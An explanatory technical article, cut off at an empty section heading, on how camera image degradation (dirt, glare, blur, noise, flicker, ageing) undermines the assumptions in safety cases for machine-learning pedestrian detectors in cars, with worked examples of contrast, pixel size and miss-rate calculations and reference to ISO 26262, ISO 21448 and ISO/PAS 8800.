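# Camera signal quality as an assumption in the safety case for automotive machine-learning perception

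## What camera signal quality is and how it is lost

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving carry cameras, and a neural network searches the images for pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs. Camera signal quality is how faithfully the image that reaches this network shows the scene. Engineers describe it with measurable properties such as sharpness, noise, contrast and the unobstructed share of the view. Degradation is any loss of that quality, whatever the cause, such as a badly seated lens or a splash of mud.

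Suppose a car is driving on a salted road on a winter afternoon, shortly before sunset. Dried salt covers the windscreen in front of the camera, and the sun is low behind a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The salt scatters sunlight across the whole image, so the pedestrian's dark coat barely differs from the dark road. The network may not detect the pedestrian at all, although no part of the car has broken. A white paper on automotive cameras by the engineers' association IEEE (2018) shows a real example in two successive video frames from a car with a dirty windscreen entering a tunnel. In the first frame, sunlight on the dust makes the car ahead almost invisible. In the second, a few milliseconds later, the tunnel roof blocks the sun and the car ahead is clearly visible through the same dirt.

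Dirt alone does not always do this much harm. AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), a series of track tests by the American motoring association, found that a dirty windscreen hardly affected lane keeping and automatic emergency braking, and none of the runs with a dirty windscreen ended in a collision. In simulated rain, however, 17 percent of runs at 25 mph and 33 percent at 35 mph did. The tunnel frames suggest one reason why results on dirt can differ so much, which is that the harm depends on where the light comes from.

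The network in these examples is a detector, which finds objects in an image and marks where each one is, usually with a box. Its performance is measured by recall, the share of real objects that it finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are real. If 100 pedestrians appear in the test images and the detector reports 95, of which 90 are real, its recall is 90 percent and its precision about 95 percent. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 10 percent. If developers let the detector report objects with lower confidence, recall can rise while precision falls, so neither number means much alone. Many researchers therefore quote average precision. In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci compute it as the mean precision at 40 evenly spaced levels of recall, and they count a car as found only if the detector's box overlaps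 the true one by at least 70 percent.

A manufacturer putting such a detector on the road needs a safety case (also called an assurance case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is acceptably safe. The argument covers a particular operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system should work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point to a gap that matters for cameras. An operational design domain describes the world in human terms such as weather and road type, but the detector receives pixels, which an ageing sensor can change even when the scene is the same.

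### From the scene to the network

In IEEE's white paper, the imaging chain is the path from the light source to the image in memory. Every stage loses some of the signal. A later stage can amplify a faint difference between a pedestrian and the road, but it cannot restore a difference that has already been lost.

Signal quality is first lost in the scene and the air. At night a pedestrian reflects little light, and fog or rain scatters part of it before it reaches the car. These effects reduce contrast, the difference in brightness between an object and its background relative to their total brightness. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues drove a car with a production camera and a production radar towards car-shaped targets on a proving ground, by day and by night. Darkness alone markedly lowered the camera's detection rate, but did not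 notably affect the radar, which emits its own waves.

The light next passes through the windscreen, where the salt film scatters sunlight into the camera and reduces contrast, an effect optical engineers call veiling glare. Suppose that one pixel on the pedestrian's coat collects 20 units of light and one on the road beside it collects 40. The contrast is (40 − 20) / (40 + 20), or about 0.33. If the film adds 200 units of scattered sunlight to both, the pixels read 220 and 240. The difference is still 20, but the contrast drops to about 0.04. The added light also increases the noise, which grows roughly with the square root of the amount of light. If each unit is one photon, the noise on the brighter pixel rises from about 6 to about 15, so the difference falls from about three times the noise to about 1.3 times.

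Parking and surround-view cameras are mounted outside the car body, with no wiper to clear dirt from them. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) separates opaque soiling (mud, dust, snow) from translucent soiling (water), since mud can block the view completely while a water drop distorts it. The natural measure of soiling is the area it blocks. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each tile is covered, which also shows where the camera's view is blocked.

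Even a spotless windscreen affects sharpness, which is usually measured by the modulation transfer function (MTF). When a camera photographs a chart of black and white stripes, broad stripes come out black and white, but very fine ones blur into grey. The MTF gives the fraction of the contrast that the camera preserves at each fineness of stripe. Engineers often summarise it with one number. MTF50 is the fineness at which half of the contrast remains, and MTF10, where a tenth remains, is near the limit of what the camera can resolve. Engineers can also state how much contrast remains at a chosen fineness. The finest pattern that a sensor can record has half a cycle per pixel, where a cycle is one black stripe and one white stripe. According to *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023), suppliers of driver assistance systems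 have begun to set requirements at half that limit.

The traditional criterion for windscreens is refractive power, the degree to which the glass acts as a weak lens. This weak lens combines with the camera's lens and can sharpen the image in one direction while blurring it in another. In *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*, Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023) photographed a test chart with and without a windscreen in front of the camera. The windscreen cut the vertical MTF value from 52 to 39 percent but raised the two horizontal values from 45 and 47 percent to 52 and 54 percent. The camera lens was slightly out of focus, and the focus shift from the windscreen partly cancelled that error in the horizontal direction. Separate measurements of the windscreen and camera are therefore not enough to determine image sharpness in the finished car.

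Most wide-angle lenses are sharper at the centre than at the edge, and *SOLAS* (2025) shows the size of the effect in simulated driving scenes. Before the simulation included a real fisheye lens, MTF50 was between 0.2 and 0.25 cycles per pixel across the image. With the lens, it fell by 0.057 in a middle ring and by 0.086 near the edge, while the centre kept its contrast. A single sharpness figure therefore describes the camera's view of the road ahead better than its view of a pedestrian coming from the side. The edge is also darker. IEEE's white paper reports wide-angle lenses that deliver less than half the central brightness there, and correcting for this electronically amplifies the noise along with the image.

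Light also reflects inside the camera. This causes flare, which appears as scattered bright spots or a general haze, and ghosts, which are faint copies of a lamp in the wrong place. Lens coatings suppress much of this reflection, but *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that plastic and painted surfaces inside the housing still reflect light.

The image sensor then turns light into electrical charge, one pixel at a time. Signal quality at this stage is measured by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of the wanted signal relative to random variation. Low light and heat both lower this ratio. According to IEEE's white paper, the leakage current that dominates sensor noise at high temperatures doubles about every 10 °C, so a camera behind a sunlit windscreen, 30 °C warmer than in the laboratory, has about eight times as much of it. *Computer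 vision in automated parking systems* (2021) reports that sensor makers use their own methods to measure noise, which makes their SNR figures hard to compare.

A longer exposure reduces noise by gathering more light, but it increases motion blur. At 30 frames per second, a pixel can collect light for at most 33.3 milliseconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 46 centimetres. At 60 frames per second, the limit is half as long. Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light that a camera can record in one image. A tunnel mouth or a low sun exceeds the range of any single exposure, so high-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them.

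Merging exposures also introduces defects. Moving objects shift between the exposures and acquire coloured or doubled edges. A brighter area can also be noisier than a darker one, because just above the brightness at which the long exposure saturates, the camera has to use the short one, which has collected few photons there. In an example from IEEE's white paper, reducing these dips in SNR meant cutting the dynamic range from 144 to 120 decibels, or from about 16 million to one down to one million to one. A camera with the higher dynamic range on its data sheet may therefore be worse for detecting a pedestrian at a tunnel exit.

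Flicker arises at the same stage and can make an image wrong even when every component works as designed. LED traffic lights and headlamps switch on and off many times a second, too fast for the eye to see. A lamp that pulses 100 times a second and is lit for a tenth of each cycle stays dark for nine milliseconds at a time, and in bright daylight a camera's exposure can fall entirely within that gap. IEEE's white paper shows a red light on in one frame and off in the next, though a person at the roadside would have seen it shine steadily.

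The sensor sends raw data to the image signal processor, the chip or circuit that fills in missing colours, removes noise, merges the exposures and sharpens edges. Manufacturers long tuned these steps for human viewers, whose needs differ from a detector's. Noise removal can erase fine detail. Artificial sharpening makes images more pleasing to people, but *Computer vision in automated parking systems* warns that it can make edge detection and feature extraction less accurate. The processor also complicates measurement, because many standard tests of sharpness and noise assume that twice the light gives twice the signal. That assumption fails when the processor brightens dark regions and dims bright ones, each by a different amount. Brightening dark regions can also reveal ghosts of headlamps that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

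Compression and the data link are the last stages where signal quality can be lost. Compression makes the image small enough to send to the car's central computer, but it permanently discards some detail. The link can drop frames, or the image can freeze. The measures for these faults are simple, such as the number of missing frames and the age of the latest frame. They are essential because a frozen image that shows where a pedestrian stood a second ago may still have excellent sharpness, contrast and SNR.

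*Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* classifies 30 causes of disturbance and simulates two of them, obstruction and windscreen distortion, singly and together. The detector's loss of performance with both present differed from the sum of the two separate losses, so a laboratory that tests each cause on its own will misjudge the effect of a dirty, distorted windscreen. IEEE's working group wanted a measure that engineers could apply at every stage of the chain. It proposed contrast detection probability, which is roughly how likely a given difference in brightness is to remain distinguishable at that stage. IEEE (2025) has since published the group's full standard for automotive image quality.

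### How degradations behave in time

When choosing a remedy, the timing of a degradation matters more than its physical cause. A factory measurement cannot detect mud that appears three years later, and a monitor designed to detect sudden changes may miss a lens that was slightly out of focus from the first day.

| Behaviour in time | Examples | When someone or something can notice it |
|---|---|---|
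| Fixed at manufacture | Lens focus error, windscreen curvature, poor match between the two | Before delivery, on the assembled car |
| Slow | Scratches, tar, discoloured lens, drifting focus | At inspections, or by comparison over months |
| Sudden | Mud, low sun, condensation, electronic faults | Only while driving |
| Deliberate | Dazzling with a laser | Only while driving |

Manufacturing tolerances are small, but they affect every car. The main example in Braun's *Automotive mass production of camera systems* (2022) is the inspection limit at the end of the production line, which determines whether a camera passes or is scrapped. Choosing that limit well requires knowing how much blur the detector tolerates. Wolf and colleagues add that the supplier tests the windscreen before it is fitted to a car body, and that fitting changes its shape and tension. They argue that limits on separate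 parts can therefore reject good parts and pass bad ones.

Slow degradation has years to accumulate. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, cites an average vehicle age of 12.1 years in 2021. The study concentrated on damage from real use that ordinary durability tests may miss, such as pitting, scratches, tree sap and road tar. Climate chambers and vibration tables reproduce heat, water and shaking well enough, but not a decade of gravel impacts. A slow loss is also hard to notice because the image changes little from one day to the next.

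Sudden degradations vary in how long they last. Low sun may blind a camera for a few seconds until the road bends. Condensation can form when a car moves from warmth into cold, typically when it leaves a parking garage, according to the insurer AXA. Mud stays until rain or a cleaning jet removes it. Someone can also degrade the signal on purpose. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a test in which a laser rangefinder below a stop sign dazzled the camera, so the detector missed the sign. The detector found the sign again with HDR switched on.

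Repairs fit more than one of these categories. A new windscreen changes the image suddenly, like a fault, but the change lasts for years, like a manufacturing tolerance. Given the measurements by Wolf and colleagues, a replacement that meets its specification may make the camera's image sharper or blurrier, and the only way to find out which is to test the camera behind the new glass.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

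Two international standards cover different parts of the safety of car electronics. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, where a broken part or a software error stops the system from doing what its designers specified. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers systems that work as designed but still make the car dangerous because the design has limits.

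ISO 21448 calls such a limit a functional insufficiency, and it calls the circumstance that turns the limit into a wrong output a triggering condition. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch describe how a triggering condition activates the insufficiency and makes the detector's output wrong, which may lead the vehicle to do something hazardous. In the winter example, the triggering condition is the low sun on the salt, and the insufficiency is the detector's inability to find a person at very low contrast. The wrong output is the missing pedestrian, and the hazard is that the car does not brake. Whether harm follows depends on the rest of the system, since a radar might still detect the pedestrian.

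Many degradations are clearly either faults, such as a broken data cable, or triggering conditions, such as fog. A dirty lens is harder to place, and specialists classify it differently. Ceccarelli and Secci analyzed the camera part by part using failure mode and effects analysis, a classic method for finding out how components fail. They list dirt as a failure of the lens, in the same table as dead pixels and electrical overload. Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, lists dirt as an adverse environmental condition, along with rain, fog and ice.

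There are arguments for treating dirt on the lens as a triggering condition under ISO 21448 and for treating it as a fault. ISO 21448 seems the better fit because no electronic part has malfunctioned. But dirt is a state of the vehicle, since unlike fog it travels with the car through every road and weather condition in the operational design domain until somebody washes it off. And if the dirt remains because the pump for a lens-cleaning nozzle has failed, it is the result of an ordinary fault. Moisture fits both categories even more clearly. In Ceccarelli and Secci's analysis, condensation on the lens alters the image, while condensation inside the camera body can stop the image altogether.

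The question matters in practice because separate teams often carry out the two analyses. Engineers looking for faults may treat the camera as sound as long as its electronics respond. Engineers looking for functional insufficiencies start, as ISO 21448 does, from a fault-free system, and may assume the camera is in factory condition. Both teams can therefore miss a scratched, salt-covered windscreen unless the manufacturer names it in one of the analyses and assigns someone to deal with it.

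## Why the safety argument depends on input quality

In its safety case, a manufacturer can either show that the detector still finds pedestrians through a scratched, salt-covered windscreen, or assume that the detector will never have to work behind one and then make sure that this is true. Engineers at Bosch, some of them working with the University of York, have published safety cases for pedestrian detection that use both approaches.

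### The detector's contract

*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) outlines a safety argument for a neural network that detects objects in camera images so that a self-driving car can avoid collisions. Its top claim, G1, is that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies in object detection is acceptable. G1 does not cover hardware failures or software errors, which need a separate argument under ISO 26262.

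Testing G1 requires knowing what the detector has to do. In the paper's template, the detector must locate people from a distance X1 with a lateral accuracy X2, at a miss rate of X3 and a false alarm rate of X4. The right values depend on the rest of the car. Detecting people at 10 metres is enough only if the car is moving slowly enough to stop within that distance, and a higher miss rate is tolerable if a radar detects some of the people the camera misses.

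Because of these dependencies, Burton and colleagues recommend design by contract, a method in which each component has a set of assumptions and a set of guarantees that apply only while the assumptions hold. One component's guarantee can serve as the next one's assumption. For example, if the camera's developer guarantees a certain sharpness, the detector's developer can rely on it. If a dirty windscreen makes the image worse than the detector's contract assumes, the detector's guarantee no longer applies, and it could miss pedestrians without breaching the contract.

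The contract for object detection rests on three typical assumptions:

- A1 concerns the environment, for example which types of object the car will meet and how often.
- A2 concerns the attributes of the inputs, for example that the camera's resolution is sufficient to detect persons at 100 metres with the required accuracy.
- A3 concerns the potential of the method, namely that the chosen type of network could meet the requirements, given the right settings and training data.

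Camera signal quality belongs under A2. The example in A2, resolution, is the easiest attribute to guarantee because a camera's pixel count stays the same when it gets dirty. Sharpness, contrast, noise and the unobstructed share of the view all change during the car's life, so A2 is much harder to keep true for them than for resolution.

A3 also depends on A2. In a later safety case, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018), in *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*, justified choosing a convolutional neural network, the standard type for images, by its victories in image classification contests. They explicitly assumed that contest performance would carry over to driving. This holds only if the car's images are about as good as the contest images, so the evidence for A3 already depends on a certain signal quality.

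Below G1, Burton and colleagues set out sub-goals that each cover a known cause of wrong outputs, and two of these concern the camera. G5 is that the detector tolerates differences between its training platform and the one in the car. The image filters and buffers that process the picture before it reaches the network may differ between the two, and the network may have come to depend on a hidden feature of the training set-up. G6 is that the detector tolerates changes in the surrounding system, such as a different camera lens or installation height. Manufacturers often reuse a detector across car models and replace parts to cut costs. According to the paper, the resulting errors may not show up in development or regression testing but can degrade performance on the road.

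Someone has to ensure that an assumption such as A2 holds, while a sub-goal such as G6 requires evidence that the detector copes. The same event can fall under either. If a manufacturer puts replacement windscreens under A2, it has to ensure that new glass preserves the signal, for instance by having workshops test the camera after fitting the glass. If it puts them under G6, it has to test the detector behind many different windscreens. If it does neither, the safety case has a gap, even if every document in it is correct.

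In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) distinguish two weaknesses of the network. It lacks robustness if it performs worse when something disturbs its input, such as dust, raindrops, squashed insects or lost data packets. A different lens or mounting position exposes a lack of generalisation, because the input no longer resembles the training data. To test the network, engineers can imitate many disturbances by altering existing images, but for a change of camera they should ideally use images from the new camera.

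### Two safety cases for pedestrian detection

The 2018 safety case uses goal structuring notation, which diagrams the reasoning and evidence behind each claim. Its top goal is that the pedestrian detector does what its designers intended. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton list three reasons it might not: the intended task may be more varied than the specification, the specification may describe the world badly, or the trained network may rest on invalid assumptions.

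Camera degradation can affect three parts of the safety argument. The hazard analysis has to identify conditions such as low sun and fog, the descriptions of the test data have to match the real environment, and the evidence about the neural network has to show how well it tolerates faulty inputs. The manufacturer also needs a documented plan for verifying that the detector still meets its safety requirements after any change in the target platform.

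The same paper proposes measures for use on the road. If the detector performs worse at very low contrast, the system could suspend classification whenever it detects such contrast. It could also adjust the detector's confidence for small objects, for blur caused by the car's speed, and for poor contrast or light. The safety case then no longer has to assume that low contrast won't occur, because the car checks for it. But suspending classification leaves the car without camera-based pedestrian detection just when people are hard to see, so the safety argument depends on what the car does next. Other sensors may not be able to take over. The paper opens with the example of a cold, foggy environment that blurs the camera images and ices up the radar.

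The 2018 requirements leave their numbers blank. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) fills in some of them for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing on a British road, in daylight and variable weather. The car has to stop if a pedestrian is crossing. Its camera delivers 30 images a second, each 1280 by 960 pixels.

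Under requirement RQ1, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing when the car is 50 metres away. The stated stopping distance is also around 50 metres, based on an assumed speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, the car would actually stop in three seconds and 25 metres. The 50-metre figure therefore leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, for detecting the pedestrian, confirming the detection and deciding to brake. RQ1.1 adds that the detector should miss a pedestrian in no more than one in five frames.

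Several of the researchers' other requirements concern the camera. They trained a detector on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, and checked both the detector and the data against each requirement.

| Requirement | What it demands | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| RQ3 | The detector performs as required despite defined component failures | Could not be assessed, since no wear model and no test images from worn sensors existed |
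| RQ7 | The format of the images represents what the car's own sensors capture | Met, because the resolutions are compatible |
| RQ8 | The sensor position represents that on the car | Met, with the camera below the mirror in the data and above it in the car |
| RQ11 | The images cover a sufficient range of distances from the crossing | Not met, because most pedestrians are very close to the car |
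| RQ13 | The images include the effects of identified failures | Not met, because the data contain no such images |

Gauerhof and colleagues are too generous in judging RQ7 met. They introduce the requirement because two lenses can differ in distortion, darkening at the image edges and colour fringing, but they assess only resolution, even though they mention under RQ3 that the videos came from consumer cameras. By their own reasoning, RQ7 is still open. Resolution is also the example in A2, and in both cases it is used in place of properties that are harder to check.

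Unlike A2, RQ3 and RQ13 require the detector to cope with some degradation. The paper's reason is that lens scratches are generally unavoidable, so the training and test images must include the effects of normal wear. The paper leaves failures that nobody specified or foresaw to the safety case for the whole vehicle. The researchers concluded, as they had expected, that a public dataset was not sufficient for their scenario. The exercise was still useful, because an overall detection score on the same videos would not have revealed that none were filmed through worn lenses.

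### From metres to pixels

A2 and RQ1 are stated in metres, but a network receives pixels. The conversion between them is simple for a lens without distortion:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × height of the person / distance

The focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle. If the image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers a viewing angle of 50 degrees (an assumed but plausible value), the focal length is 640 / tan 25°, or about 1,370 pixels. A person 1.7 metres tall is then about 23 pixels high at 100 metres and 47 at 50 metres. A child 1.1 metres tall is about 15 pixels high at 100 metres and 30 at 50 metres.

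These numbers can be compared with the miss rates in the 2020 study. Its measure is the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of false alarm levels. For unobstructed pedestrians the results were:

| Height of the pedestrian in the image | Log-average miss rate | Distance of a 1.7 m person with the assumed lens |
|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 46.8% | 47–31 m |
| 75–100 pixels | 20.2% | 31–23 m |
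| 100–200 pixels | 8.0% | 23–12 m |

At 50 metres, where the car has to recognise the pedestrian, an adult appears slightly smaller than the smallest size group the researchers measured, and the detector missed nearly half of the people in that group. The miss rate falls to 8 percent only within 23 metres, but a car braking from 60 km/h at the assumed rate needs 25 metres to stop. These distances are approximate because the JAAD videos came from cameras with other lenses. Still, the detector has little margin at 50 metres, even with images from undamaged cameras.

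Pixel count also doesn't measure how much contrast the image preserves. A leg about 15 centimetres wide covers roughly two pixels at 100 metres. The leg and an equally wide gap beside it make one cycle of about four pixels, or 0.24 cycles per pixel. A camera with an MTF50 of 0.24 therefore preserves half of the contrast between leg and gap at 100 metres. If a film of dirt or a badly matched windscreen halves the MTF50 to 0.12, the camera preserves that much contrast only up to 50 metres, even though the person at 100 metres is still 23 pixels high and the resolution on the data sheet is the same.

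So besides resolution, a usable version of A2 has to state at least a minimum contrast at a given fineness of detail, a maximum noise level and a minimum clear view. These limits have to hold in the parts of the image where pedestrians appear.

### Known quality and determinable quality

A contract for a pedestrian detector can state A2 as the assumption that the quality of the camera signal is known or can be determined. Showing that the quality is known requires quite different evidence from showing that it can be determined.

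Quality is known if the manufacturer has specified it and confirmed it by measurement before release. Suppose the specification requires every car to leave the factory with at least 40 percent contrast at a chosen fineness of detail. The evidence would include measurements on assembled cars, since Wolf and colleagues found that measuring the windscreen and the camera separately is not enough. It would also include tests of the detector on images with as little as 40 percent contrast, so that the tests cover the worst car the factory ships.

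Such evidence describes the car only on the day of the measurement. To extend it over the car's life, the manufacturer has to show either that quality stays above the limit or that the detector tolerates the loss. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) recommends planning for this when collecting data. Its list of factors includes tolerances in the mounting position of sensors and predictable changes over the product's lifetime, such as sensor ageing. This works for gradual, predictable losses, but not for sudden ones such as mud on the lens.

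Quality is determinable if it is not fixed in advance but can be measured or estimated. During development, engineers can grade every test image for sharpness, noise and contrast to find out what range of quality the tests covered. This is useful, and for many datasets nobody has done it, but the grades don't measure the quality of the image in a particular car five years later. To estimate that, the car needs a monitor that checks signal quality while it is driving.

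A safety case that relies on a monitor has to show that the monitor measures real degradations correctly, that its alarm threshold matches the point where the detector starts missing too many people, and that the alarm comes early enough for the car to react. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) explains why this is difficult with a camera alone. Degradations can be gradual, affect only part of the image or occur in mixtures, and they are extremely hard to label at scale in real data. The paper also points out that measures of how good an image looks do not measure how reliably a network perceives its contents. A monitor could therefore measure image quality accurately and still be a poor guide to safety.

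Detectors attach a confidence value to each detection, but this value is not a reliable sign of whether the image is good enough. Willers and colleagues warn that networks trained in the usual way tend to be overconfident, and that networks built from a very common type of unit can become arbitrarily confident about inputs far from their training data. Abrecht and colleagues add that even a calibrated network, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, loses that calibration on data unlike those used in training. The detector's confidence is therefore least trustworthy on badly degraded images, where a manufacturer would most need it. In addition, a detector that misses a pedestrian usually outputs nothing at that location, so there is no detection to which a low confidence value could be attached.

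The two readings of A2 depend on each other. A monitor needs a threshold, which has to come from tests of the detector at known levels of quality. A factory measurement needs something to confirm that it still applies after a stone chip or a windscreen replacement. A safety case could reasonably claim that quality is known at delivery and can be determined afterwards, if it contains the evidence for both.

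*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, distinguishes confidence in the evidence and in the reasoning from confidence in the asserted context, the background facts that the argument takes as given. Signal quality is part of that context, and it is a weak point in the argument. A flawless test report increases confidence in the evidence, but it cannot show that cars on the road deliver images like those in the test. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, lists assumptions about the environment and the surrounding system among the things to check before accepting a performance claim, along with representative test data and statistical significance.

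### How degradation breaks the inference

The inference from test results to performance on the road is the step most vulnerable to a false A2. A team measures a miss rate on test images and infers that the detector will miss about the same share of pedestrians in use. This inference depends on the images in use resembling the test images. The resemblance matters because, as *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) notes, neural networks interpolate very well between the data they have seen but do not extrapolate well beyond the limits of that data.

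Even if the detector behaves identically on the road and in the test at every level of quality, its overall miss rate can change, because the mixture of quality levels changes. The overall miss rate is

M = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + …

where q is the share of frames at a given quality level and m is the miss rate at that level. (This assumes that frames at each level contain about the same number of pedestrians.)

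Suppose, for illustration, that a detector misses 2 percent of pedestrians on clear frames and 40 percent on degraded ones. If 1 percent of the test frames are degraded, the measured miss rate is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 40, or about 2.4 percent. If 10 percent of frames on the road are degraded, the miss rate there is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40, or 5.8 percent. This is more than double the test result, even though the network is the same and the test was done correctly.

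Suppose that a monitor withdraws the function on nine in ten degraded frames. Out of every 100 frames, 90 clear ones and one degraded one remain, and the miss rate on them is (90 × 2 + 1 × 40) / 91, which is again about 2.4 percent. The test result is valid again, but only for the frames on which the function still runs, and the car has to do without it on the other nine. If the monitor also gives a false alarm on 5 percent of the clear frames, the function is unavailable for 13.5 frames in every 100.

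This result also depends on which degraded frames the monitor lets through. If it lets through the worst ones, where the miss rate is 80 percent rather than 40, the miss rate on the remaining frames is about 2.9 percent. A monitor that catches nine in ten degraded frames can therefore be less useful than that figure suggests if the quality it measures does not correlate with missed pedestrians.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build the same kind of sum into a formal safety case. They start from an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by the perception system and divide it among hazardous patterns of error. They then split the rate of each pattern by perception condition, giving each condition its own error rate and frequency. Their argument assumes that all other components of the car operate as designed, though they mention that one could instead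 assume a certain camera failure rate for a camera-based detector. Neither assumption accounts for a salt-covered windscreen, because the camera behind it has not failed. The calculation can include it only as a perception condition, with its own frequency and error rate.

The averages also don't show how misses are distributed over time. Because mud stays on the lens, degraded frames come in long runs. Willers and colleagues observe that a miss in one frame may do no harm, since software that tracks objects over time can bridge the gap, while misses in several consecutive frames are much more serious. If misses in successive frames were independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian five times in a row, which is a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second, would be about 1 in 300 million at a miss rate of 2 percent and about 1 in 100 at 40 percent. Real misses are not independent, because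 a pedestrian who is hard to see in one frame tends to be hard to see in the next, so both chances are higher. But the comparison shows that a twentyfold rise in the miss rate per frame can increase the chance of consecutive misses by far more than twentyfold.

Both factors in the sum need evidence. The miss rate on degraded images is hard to estimate from an ordinary test set because it contains few of them. A set of 10,000 pedestrians with 1 percent in degraded images has only 100 such cases. If the detector misses 40 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent, which puts the overall miss rate on the road between 4.8 and 6.8 percent. Adding more degraded images to the same set would make the overall score unrepresentative, a problem that Willers and colleagues raise for rare situations in general. It is better to test each quality level on its own set and weight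 the results by how often each level occurs.

The levels should also be defined by measured quality, not by weather. In the 2020 crossing study, the detector missed 39.3 percent of the smallest unobstructed pedestrians in the snow images, compared with 46.8 percent in the data as a whole. The researchers note that the snow in these videos was on the ground and not falling. Dark figures may stand out well against a white background, which would explain the result. A test report that listed this result under "snow" would suggest that the detector copes with snow in general, although it had never been tested in falling snow or with slush on the windscreen.

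It is even harder to establish how often each quality level occurs, because that depends on roads, climates and how often owners wash their cars. The economist Frank Knight, cited in the Fraunhofer paper, distinguished decisions under risk, where the decision maker knows the probabilities, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are unknown. Releasing a car without field data on how often its camera is degraded is a decision under uncertainty, even if engineers have measured the miss rates precisely in the laboratory.

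### Ageing cameras and the standards

Willers and colleagues at Bosch list nine safety concerns, defined as underlying issues of deep learning that may affect safety. Camera degradation is relevant to at least three of them. First, development data may approximate the real world poorly, for instance because they ignore variations in how sensors are mounted. Second, the distribution of the input data may shift over time. Third, networks are brittle, so noise or certain weather conditions can disrupt them.

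Abrecht and colleagues expand the list to fourteen concerns in their 2024 revision and place sensor ageing under distributional shift over time, along with changing seasons and new clothing fashions. Deep learning relies on the data in use coming from the same, unchanging distribution as the data in development. An ageing sensor breaks this condition, as does a new type of vehicle. They treat a different camera or different image processing as a separate concern, domain mismatch. If the test images come from a different camera than the car's, the test cannot accurately estimate performance on the road, and the error stays hidden unless someone examines the network on images from the car's camera. They add that images from several cameras can be useful if developers choose them deliberately, as extra variety in training or as a robustness test.

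Treating camera ageing as a shift in the data has one drawback, because each camera ages in its own way. A new type of vehicle on the road affects every car at once, so the manufacturer can respond by retraining the network and updating the whole fleet. Willers and colleagues give continual updating as one of two remedies for shifts over time, along with reliable confidence information. But an update trained on typical ten-year-old cameras might help the average old car and do nothing for one whose camera has a deep scratch across the middle of its view. It could also make the detector slightly worse in new cars.

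Abrecht and colleagues summarise two relevant clauses of ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies published in 2022. Clause 11 requires the manufacturer to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires it to monitor vehicles in use, both to check the risk estimate and to identify new risks as circumstances change. A manufacturer could use this monitoring to collect the missing data on how often cameras are degraded, but only if its cars record signal quality. The standard also calls for quantitative acceptance criteria but leaves the values to the manufacturer.

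ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Its scope includes deriving safety requirements for the AI function, the quality and completeness of data, architectural measures against failures, and the evidence that an assurance argument needs. The data requirements have to mention camera condition explicitly, because a dataset can have perfect labels and cover every type of pedestrian yet contain no image from a worn lens.

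The Fraunhofer paper cites a general ISO definition from 2019, under which an assurance argument includes explicit assumptions as well as evidence. For a camera, an explicit assumption would name the quality measure, the limit and the part of the image it applies to. There is no standard formula for the limit. Willers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often cannot derive analytically the threshold at which a network counts as safe, so the lowest acceptable sharpness or contrast has to come from experiments with the detector itself.

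## The case for settling quality before release

Experiments can show how much blur a detector tolerates, but a carmaker can use the result only if its lens, camera and windscreen suppliers all measure blur in the same way. Camera and standards engineers therefore tend to start from measurement. They think the manufacturer should specify the camera, measure it with agreed methods and reject units that fall short, so that its quality is known before anyone drives the car. They also think the manufacturer should train and test the detector on images from the same imaging chain.

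Engineers in a laboratory also know exactly what is in front of the camera, so they can compare its image with a chart whose edges and grey tones they have measured. A car on the road has to judge its camera from images of unfamiliar scenes, where a blurred lens and fog can both make a shape look soft and grey.

### Why carmakers needed a common standard

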